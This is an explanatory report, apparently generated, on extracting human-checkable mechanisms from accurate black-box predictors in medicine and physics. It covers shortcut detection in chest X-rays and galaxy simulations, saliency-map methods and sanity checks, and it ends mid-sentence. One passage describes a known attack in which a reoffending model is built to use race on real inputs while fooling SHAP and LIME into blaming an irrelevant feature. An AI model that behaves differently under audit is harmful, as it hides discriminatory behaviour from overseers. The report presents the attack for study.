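# Extracting human-checkable mechanisms from accurate black-box predictors in medicine and physics

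## What it means to extract a mechanism from a predictor

Machine-learning models sometimes predict facts about patients or physical systems that experts did not think the data contained. Extracting a mechanism from such a model means working out what in the data makes the prediction possible and stating it in a form that people can check. Researchers in medicine and physics do this because a good prediction may point to something nobody has described yet, though it may also reflect something uninteresting, such as which hospital took the image.

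Deep Patient, a neural network that Miotto and colleagues described in 2016, is an early medical example. It predicts later illnesses from a patient's medical records, including schizophrenia, attention-deficit disorder and severe diabetes, and does so more accurately than competing models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses it to ask what a scientist can learn from such a model. A doctor would want to know which entries in the records matter, and why. They could be early symptoms, side effects of a drug, or traces of what earlier doctors already suspected. The same question applies to networks that predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, or sudden cardiac death from a routine electrocardiogram.

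### Predictors, mechanisms and scores

A black-box predictor is a model whose predictions are accurate but whose reasons nobody can read from its parameters. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares such a model with a readable one, using data about Portuguese school students. The readable one is a linear model that predicts a mathematics grade (out of 20) as 10.46, plus 0.77 for every point by which the student's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. The 0.77 is the strength of the association, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. A three-layer neural network fitted to all the attributes in the dataset predicts better, reducing the mean squared error on test students from 16.0 to 8.9. But its weights can't be read this way, because the effect of each one depends on all the others: a large weight may raise the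 predicted grade, lower it or do nothing.

A human-checkable mechanism is an equation or a statement about measurable quantities that a person can test without the model. An example is "Students with better Portuguese grades tend to have better mathematics grades." This is a broad use of the word "mechanism". *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) follows a stricter usage from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of entities and the activities that change them. Many checkable statements don't meet that definition because they include a quantity and a direction but not what produces the link.

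Developers test how well a model predicts on held-out data, which are cases kept out of training. A common measure in medicine is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* calculates it from every pair of one positive and one negative case. A pair counts 1 if the positive case has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs.

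Suppose three patients with a disease get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy people get 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient with each healthy person gives 12 pairs. A pair earns one point if the patient scores higher and half a point if they tie. The patient at 0.9 earns 4 points, the patient at 0.6 earns 3, and the patient at 0.4 earns 2.5, including the tie. The AUROC is therefore 9.5 / 12, or about 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not mean that the model labels 79% of people correctly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all seven by ten would not change it.

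### Three claims that are easy to run together

A study that explains a predictor tends to make three claims: that the model predicts well, that the explanation is faithful (it correctly describes what the model computes), and that the explanation is true of the world.

A study of chest X-rays by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) shows that an explanation can correctly identify what a network relies on without identifying signs of disease. Oh and Jin (2026) discuss the study in detail in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. The networks detected a viral respiratory infection and did well on held-out images. Maps of the influential regions highlighted some areas with no disease, including the image edges and the laterality markers, which tell left from right on the film. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed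 the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks did depend on the markers. They did so because the positive and negative images came from different sources, which differed in such details. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

A radiologist who looks at the good scores might explain that the networks respond only to cloudy patches in the lungs. That explanation would be unfaithful to the networks, even though they predict well. The researchers' own explanation was faithful, but it would be false as an account of the disease, since a letter on a film has nothing to do with a virus. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon. The radiologist's explanation would be a persuasive artifact, an explanation that experts find plausible but that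 is unfaithful to the model or reflects a shortcut.

Unfaithful explanations are easy to produce on purpose. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, score each input feature by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated a known attack on both, using models that follow one rule on real people and another on altered inputs. In a test on predicting reoffending, the rule for real people used only race, but LIME ranked a made-up, irrelevant feature first for every person, and SHAP did so for 91%. Because the attack uses models built to deceive, these figures don't estimate how often the methods mislead on ordinary models, but they do show that a sensible-looking chart is not evidence of faithfulness.

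In physics, researchers can simulate data from a known law and check whether the mechanism they extract matches it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law, and they changed with the sample of data. These formulas describe the network after the extra training, so they are indirect evidence about how it originally predicted orbits. Even so, each would have been wrong as a law of gravity, despite the accurate orbit predictions.

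Oh and Jin argue that improving models and explanations does not close the gap, even in the limit. Checking a model's predictions means comparing its outputs with outcomes, and checking faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check examines how the phenomenon itself works. An example that Sullivan uses for another purpose illustrates this. One program computes 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product; another sets up a chain of unfinished multiplications and then works back through it. The programs always give the same answer, but a faithful description of one is false of the other. If a natural process worked in one of these two ways, we could not determine which from a perfect record of answers and a perfect description of one program.

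On this view, a faithful explanation of a good model yields at most a candidate mechanism, which still needs support from theory or experiment. Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful, but about a more modest goal. They hold that suitably designed methods can recover facts about how an outcome is distributed given the inputs, and can quantify the uncertainty. Those facts are associations, whereas Oh and Jin are discussing causes and mechanisms, so the two positions are compatible.

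### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues that when a black box limits what scientists can learn, the main obstacle is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. The board ends up segregated. This shows how segregation could arise from fairly mild preferences, and following each coin's path adds nothing to that insight. Schelling lacked evidence that real people move house for such reasons, and only limited evidence emerged years later.

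She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The link is strong for one that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, which did poorly on diabetes without complications, though that ought to have been easy. Its developers suspected that routine screening was the cause, because having had a test predicts little if nearly everyone gets it. That suggests the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The link is weakest for a network that Wang and Kosinski (2018) built to predict sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five photographs per person, its AUROC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women, which they took as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used reflected grooming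 and how people pose for profile pictures, so its impressive score is almost no evidence about hormones.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart objects that opacity does matter. A network can explain a phenomenon the way a theory does only if it contains an explanation. Scientists typically do not know whether it contains one, so they cannot accept that explanation or reason with it. Beisbart allows that they can still use a network to infer useful information as part of a longer investigation.

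The X-ray case partly supports both sides. The drop in performance at new hospitals exposed a bad link without anyone opening the model, but the researchers had to investigate what the networks responded to in order to learn that the markers were involved. Opening the model is therefore one way to reduce link uncertainty. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* allows for this, since it holds that how much one needs to know about a model's internals depends on what one is trying to understand.

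That reply also describes a case where "link" may be the wrong word. A network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia very accurately rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low because of the way hospitals treated them. The association was real, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma protects people could do serious harm. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes the term "mechanism uncertainty" for cases where a model has found a real dependency but nobody knows what causes it, which Jensen considers a problem with machine-learning models generally. This term fits the pneumonia case better. It fits the X-ray markers less well, because that dependency did not hold at other hospitals.

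### Four questions to ask of a model

Methods for getting a hypothesis out of a predictor fall into four families, two of which are saliency maps and generative counterfactuals. A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP and LIME do a similar job for tables of numbers. A generative counterfactual is a realistic altered version of the input, produced by a second model, that shifts the prediction, such as the same X-ray with a larger heart.

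Concept discovery addresses the question "which property?" by searching the model's internal activations for directions or clusters that match something people can name. Symbolic distillation addresses "what formula?" by fitting a short equation to the behaviour of a trained network or one of its parts. It usually uses symbolic regression, a search for compact expressions that fit the data. *Explainable AI* (2026) singles out the program PySR as a strong general-purpose symbolic regression tool.

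### How far a hypothesis has been tested

All four families produce hypotheses, which can range from hunches to established results. This report uses five confirmation levels to show how strong the evidence for each one is.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Experts find the hypothesis plausible | Deep Patient's developers suspect that routine screening explains its poor results on uncomplicated diabetes |
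| 1 | It is faithful to the model | Swapping laterality markers moves the X-ray networks' output far more than swapping random patches |
| 2 | It holds in held-out data from the same source | A count of markers in unused X-rays from the same collections would show the same link with infection |
| 3 | It holds in data from another source | Patient positioning keeps its relation to the diagnosis across both X-ray datasets |
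| 4 | An intervention or a proof supports it | Newton derives Kepler's elliptical orbits from general laws of motion |

A hypothesis can skip a level. For example, the markers pass the tests at levels 1 and 2, although no radiologist would find them plausible as a sign of infection.

The positioning cue is more worrying, because it can still predict the disease in a new dataset and yet may have nothing to do with it. Oh and Jin explain why more data of the same kind cannot help. If one model responds to the disease and another to how the patient lies, and posture and disease go together in every available patient, the two models make identical predictions. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but by assumption the data contain no such patient. Someone has to create that case, for instance by imaging everyone on a ward in one fixed position. This is why replication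 and intervention are separate levels.

The physics example in the table is older than machine learning. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but did not explain why the planets moved that way. Newton's laws explained the motion and also applied to problems well beyond orbits.

### How common the practice is

Rawal and colleagues tried to count how often scientists use explanation methods to propose new hypotheses. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of articles in Scopus, a scholarly database, for "explainable artificial intelligence", "SHAP" or "interpretable machine learning", combined with any of ten terms such as "physics", "medicine" and "scientific discovery". Screening the abstracts with a language model cut the 1,151 articles found to 111, and a manual check cut those to 56, or 4.9% of the total. Thirty-nine of the 56 used SHAP.

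They call the 4.9% a lower bound, since the language model may have rejected relevant articles, and say the true share could be as high as 49%. That ceiling looks far too high, because it requires about half of the 1,040 rejected articles to have been relevant. If the language model had instead rejected half of the relevant articles, the share would be roughly 10%.

The search terms also bias the result. They included "SHAP", which inflates SHAP's 70% share, but no term specific to counterfactuals, concepts or symbolic regression. Rawal and colleagues are proposing a rival to SHAP, so SHAP's popularity is part of their case. The count also covers only whether articles proposed hypotheses, not how many of the 56 proposed one that later held up.

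## Ruling out shortcuts before explaining a prediction

If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of the model describes only the shortcut. So researchers need to look for shortcuts before they use an explanation to learn about a disease or a galaxy. The table lists five checks in a sensible order, none of which requires looking inside the model. Here, a confounder is anything related to both the outcome and how the input looks, such as age or the type of scanner.

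| Check | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test on data from another site or simulator | Cues that exist only in the original collection | Cues that both collections share |
| Predict the label from acquisition details alone, such as scanner, site and date | A strong link between the label and those details | Details that nobody recorded |
| Train the same kind of model on an outcome that the input should not reveal | Data in which a network can predict almost anything | Shortcuts specific to the real outcome |
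| Degrade or mask the input | Reliance on the part removed | A shortcut inside the part that remains |
| Match or reweight cases on suspected confounders | Those confounders, as measured | Confounders that nobody suspected |

The first check can show that something is wrong without showing what it is. The others narrow it down.

### Testing at another site

The chest X-ray networks that relied on laterality markers came from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, an audit of published COVID-19 detectors. For the 2020 preprint, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee assembled training data the same way earlier groups had, taking 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital.

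DeGrave and colleagues also built a second collection from a single region, which looked safer but did not solve the problem. Its 1,596 positive images came from a regional hospital system in Valencia, Spain, and its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital in the same region. The team trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. Each network had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from its training collection. On the collection it had not been trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.70 in one case and 0.76 in the other, so the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing.

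A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and the researchers tested two. Large networks might be unusually prone to picking up quirks of their training data, but much simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. The labels might also mean different things in different datasets. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. When the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained.

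### When two hospitals share the confounder

A good result at a second hospital is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same shortcut may work at both. Suppose staff X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed, and everyone else from behind, standing up. At both hospitals, 80% of infected patients and 30% of the others are X-rayed in bed. A model that uses only the view ranks an infected patient above an uninfected one in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. It ties in another 38%, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75 at both hospitals.

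These figures are invented, but the audit found conditions that could produce such a result. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise the X-ray view or the patient's sex also worked well at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 detector could rely on either feature there. Patient positioning was also linked to the diagnosis in both collections. To test whether the detectors used it, the researchers edited a negative image to put the shoulders in the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. The predicted odds of infection rose several hundredfold, though they stayed below 1%. Only about 4 of 1,000 random patches moved to the same place had as large an effect.

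The external scores of 0.70 and 0.76 are therefore better treated as an upper limit on what these networks had learned about the disease. According to the audit, real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That seems likely, although the audit did not measure the share directly.

Better data collection can prevent much of this. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each institution supply both positive and negative cases. Differences between institutions would then no longer correlate with the diagnosis. This would not fix the bedside example, where the confounder is present within each hospital.

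### Testing in another simulator

In cosmology, a second simulation code can serve the same purpose as a second hospital. Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, asked whether one can estimate the matter density of a universe (Ωm) from a single galaxy in it. Cosmologists normally use statistics over very many galaxies.

The data came from 2,000 simulated universes, each with its own Ωm between 0.1 and 0.5. Half were simulated with the IllustrisTNG code and half with SIMBA. The codes differ, for example, in how they model the energy that exploding stars and black holes release into the surrounding gas. The network's inputs were up to 17 properties of one galaxy, including its stellar mass, heavy-element content and maximum rotation speed. When dividing the data, the researchers kept all the galaxies from each universe together so that the network could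 not succeed by recognising a universe it had already seen.

On new IllustrisTNG universes, the typical error in Ωm was 0.034, and the network's predicted uncertainty was about 10%. Networks trained on SIMBA did about as well on SIMBA. But networks trained on one code gave the wrong value in most cases when tested on galaxies from the other.

The networks may have taken a shortcut by learning quirks of each code, or they may have learned real physics in a range of galaxies that the other code rarely produces. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the two codes make visibly different galaxies. They also propose a mechanism in which galaxies in a universe with more matter contain more dark matter, and so rotate faster for a given mass of stars.

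They also looked for a numerical artifact. In these simulations, the mass of each dark-matter particle depends directly on Ωm, so a network that could infer that mass could predict Ωm without using any physics. They thought this unlikely because the network receives a galaxy's total mass but not its number of particles, though they could not rule out an artifact entirely.

A test on the other code would not have revealed another problem. Every simulated universe had the same density of ordinary matter, 0.049. When the researchers ran six extra simulations with different values of this density, rotation speed at a given stellar mass followed the ratio between this density and Ωm more steadily than it followed Ωm alone. They describe this test as only qualitative, but if the result is right, someone extracting a hypothesis from the original data could have picked the wrong quantity.

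Later work has narrowed the gap between codes but not closed it. Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, reached about the same 10% precision with a third code, Astrid. Stellar mass, rotation speed and heavy elements were again among the most useful properties. Across four codes, their networks worked for a large fraction of galaxies but failed badly on a small fraction, and removing those galaxies improved the results a lot. To use such a network on a real galaxy, astronomers would have to recognise a failure without knowing the true Ωm.

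In *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*, Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) used maps of hydrogen rather than single galaxies. They trained a network on several simulation codes and penalised it for keeping any information that identified the code. On codes absent from training, its estimates of Ωm were about 17% better than those of an ordinary network. Because this method only removes differences between codes, it can't remove a mistake that all of them make.

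Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmology with one galaxy*, found a short formula for Ωm using IllustrisTNG galaxies and applied it to three other simulation codes. The formula kept its form, but they had to refit three coefficients for each code, one of which ranges from 4.71 in Astrid to 14.88 in SIMBA. The formula explained 77% of the variation in Ωm in IllustrisTNG, 73% in Astrid, and less in the other two. At confirmation level 3, this gives some support to the formula's form but none to its coefficients. Refitting also requires many universes with known values of Ωm, and real galaxies all come from one universe, so the formula can't be refitted to them in the same way.

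### Predicting the label from acquisition details

In the second check, researchers train a simple model on details such as the scanner, site, date and view, without the content of the image, and compare its AUROC with that of the image model. If the two are close, the image model may have learned only those details. The comparison does not prove that the image model uses them, so an edit like the marker swap is still worth doing.

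Details of how an image was made are often missing. An X-ray copied from a journal figure, for example, usually comes with no record of the machine. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for traces of these details in the images themselves. It builds detectors that each respond to a single technical property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tests whether each one can separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. The detectors could do so in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This rules out two particular shortcuts in those three collections, but the detectors did not test for others, such as patient positioning.

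### Trying an outcome that the input should not reveal

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on thousands of knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks predicted this with what Hill and colleagues call surprising accuracy, even though nobody thinks that a knee shows it.

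According to Dartmouth Health, where members of the team work, the networks relied on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinical site. These cues could plausibly predict diet because clinics with different machines may also serve communities with different diets. The researchers had only marginal success removing the cues because the networks then relied on other patterns. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

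Beans are a better choice for this check than beer. Beer drinking varies with sex, age and body weight, and a knee X-ray may well carry information about all three. A network could therefore predict beer drinking from real anatomy, even though beer leaves no mark on the knee. The check works best when the chosen outcome is unrelated to any trait the X-ray reveals.

A good score on knee X-ray data is weak evidence of a medical discovery, because the same data and methods can also produce a model that predicts whether patients like beans. The result does not show that every model trained on knee X-rays uses shortcuts.

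The galaxy study contains a similar control. Ωm and σ8, a measure of how unevenly matter is spread, both affect a simulation's starting conditions. If the networks had inferred Ωm from an artifact in those conditions, they should also have recovered σ8, but they could not. An equivalent control in research on sudden cardiac death is to test whether a model also predicts deaths unrelated to heart rhythm.

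### Degrading or masking the input

Removing part of the evidence shows whether a model relies on it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network can appear to diagnose the condition by detecting the drain. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), performance fell on two large chest X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. A network that detects drains is of little use for untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

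Masking applies the same idea to regions of the image. If a network still does well after researchers cover the lungs, it must be using something else. Even a network that uses the right region can rely on the wrong feature of it. *Mask of Truth* found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays by masking. For glaucoma, an eye disease, scores on masked photographs of the retina showed no sign of a shortcut, although other analyses suggested that there could be one.

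Degrading the whole image tests for signals that have no particular location. The best-known case is race, which clinicians cannot tell from a chest X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. AuntMinnie's *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* lists AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also predicted race accurately on datasets from other sources, so they passed the first check.

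The researchers then filtered the images, removing either the fine detail or the broad shading. TechTarget reported that the networks still detected race in images altered so heavily that the researchers could not have told what they showed. The networks are therefore very unlikely to have relied on a single local cue, such as a marker or one bone. This does not show whether the signal comes from the patient's body or the imaging machine, because exposure and image processing also affect every pixel. Even a count of the pixels of each shade of grey, which discards the anatomy, partly predicts race.

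### Matching on suspected confounders

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations in two ways. They first predicted race from a suspected confounder alone. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. They then tested the image-based networks on patients within the same range of body-mass index, and the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. For mammograms, breast density alone gave 0.54, and density with age gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. These factors can explain only a little of the networks' accuracy.

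If a confounder were responsible for a model's accuracy, that accuracy would fall once the confounder was held fixed. In the bedside example, the view-detecting model has an AUROC of 0.75 overall but exactly 0.5 among patients with the same view. Reweighting also removes the confounder's effect, without splitting the data. Counting each infected bedside patient as 0.375 of a person and each other infected patient as 3.5 people lowers the bedside share among the infected from 80% to 30%, which matches the share among the uninfected, and the model's AUROC falls to 0.5.

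Neither method can correct for something that nobody thought to measure. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the technical settings used to take an image influence the output of race-predicting networks. Early coverage by TechTarget had taken the consistent results across datasets as a sign that the imaging environment was not a significant factor. Lotter's finding is incomplete but useful, because correcting for the settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

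This explanation is incomplete because a factor can influence a prediction without accounting for it. Neither study explains an AUROC above 0.9 by a measurable property of the body or the machine. Race prediction therefore still works after several checks but has no known mechanism that a human can check, and some of what the networks detect is probably still technical.

Matching also needs overlap between the groups. The first COVID-19 collection had none, because no source supplied both positive and negative images. Weighting can't fix that, and neither can training a network to ignore the source, because it would then have to ignore the diagnosis too.

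### What has changed since these cases

Some newer work automates checks that researchers used to do by eye. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free toolkit that summarises a large image collection before training and flags images for people to review. Finding a problem at this stage takes less work than finding it after the model fails at another hospital.

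Researchers are also paying more attention to shortcuts that people cannot see. A radiologist can spot a drain or a letter on a film, but not the diffuse signal behind race prediction. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives this as a reason to develop methods that can locate shortcuts even when humans cannot see them. Such methods may have limited use for a signal spread over the whole image, because it has no single location.

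Researchers now also test pretrained models for shortcuts, because many groups start from a large pretrained model and adapt it, so a shortcut in the original can pass into many later models. *SHORTKIT-ML* offers a toolkit that searches for shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers that such a model uses to represent an image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines one pretrained medical model for shortcuts. If an embedding contains a shortcut, later models can use that information but may not.

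Researchers have also made progress on removing shortcuts. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) adapts a "teacher" network to a small set of task-relevant data, then uses it to guide a "student" network that trains on a large collection containing a shortcut. In many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut, even on images unlike those in training. This could help when nobody knows in advance what the shortcut is, but the small set has to be free of it. In the bedside example, a few hundred carefully chosen X-rays from the same wards would still contain the shortcut.

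## Saliency maps: how they are computed and which tests they fail

Once a model has passed the checks for shortcuts, researchers want to know which parts of the input it uses. For images, they usually compute a saliency map and display it as a heatmap over the picture. The many methods for computing these maps can produce different results for the same network and image.

### From gradients to Grad-CAM

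The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂f/∂x, where x is the image and f is the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes in the input, so it can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a saliency score of zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

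Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the products are the terms of the sum. In other models, the products may not add up to anything meaningful, and a pixel still gets zero if small changes to it don't affect the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The user picks a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by how far that pixel has moved:

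IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice, software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points. In the one-variable example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½ and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

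Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, usually works on a network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. That layer consists of feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the image each learned pattern occurs. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
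3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell where they are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had a 14 by 14 grid. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth shading in a published figure comes mostly from interpolation.

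### The baseline decides the answer

The function f = x₁ × x₂ shows how much a saliency map depends on the method used to compute it. At the point (2, 3), its output is 6.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

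At (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), because the derivative with respect to each input equals the other input. From the baseline (0, 0), x₂ rises steadily from 0 to 3, so the average gradient for x₁ is 1.5. Multiplying this by the change in x₁ gives a score of 1.5 × 2 = 3. The same calculation for x₂ gives 1 × 3 = 3. From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so it scores 0. The gradient for x₂ is 2 all along the path, so x₂ scores 2 × 3 = 6.

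Depending on the baseline, x₁ therefore gets either half of the total score or none of it. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the point with a baseline where both quantities are zero, and the second with one where x₁ is already 2. Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use, because both sets of scores add up to 6.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but both baselines here have an output of exactly zero. The researchers also want the baseline to represent a complete absence of signal, which favours (0, 0) if zero means "absent". In medicine it often doesn't. For example, nobody has a blood pressure of zero, and on a chest X-ray air appears black, and air around a collapsed lung is part of the evidence for the diagnosis. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the image is identical to the baseline, so it scores zero however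 much the network relies on it.

Integrated gradients scores are relative to a baseline that the user chooses, and mathematical arguments for the method do not remove this choice. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms, such as equal scores for interchangeable variables with equal values, and argued that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

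Even with the same baseline, methods can assign credit differently. For a model that outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

### Scrambling the network

A saliency map can look sensible even if it depends little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels.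 That network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced maps that did not change even when all the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, so those two methods passed the test.

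With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, which leaves the picture visible whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye could therefore accept such a map from a network that had learned nothing.

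Later work disputed what the tests show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. This partly restores the case for integrated gradients, but not for Guided Backprop, which modifies the gradients.

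Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed the weight-scrambling test on chest X-rays in Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. That study, which Adebayo also co-authored, used a different pass mark. A map passed if scrambling the weights changed it at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would.

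Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier. Given the conflicting results, running the test on one's own model makes more sense than relying on a published list of methods that pass. Even then, a method can pass without explaining anything. A pattern of random dots generated from the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely when the weights changed.

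### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that the same problem extends well beyond saliency maps. It collects cases where other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite those activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. They also include causal analyses, in which researchers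 change parts of a network and measure the effect.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The results for the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. Film reviews contain words such as "awful", and a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

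The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against alternatives. The researcher first chooses a measure of how well the explanation fits. For a saliency map, this could be the correlation between the pixels' scores and what happens to the output when someone alters those pixels. The researcher then computes the measure for the trained network and for B randomised ones:

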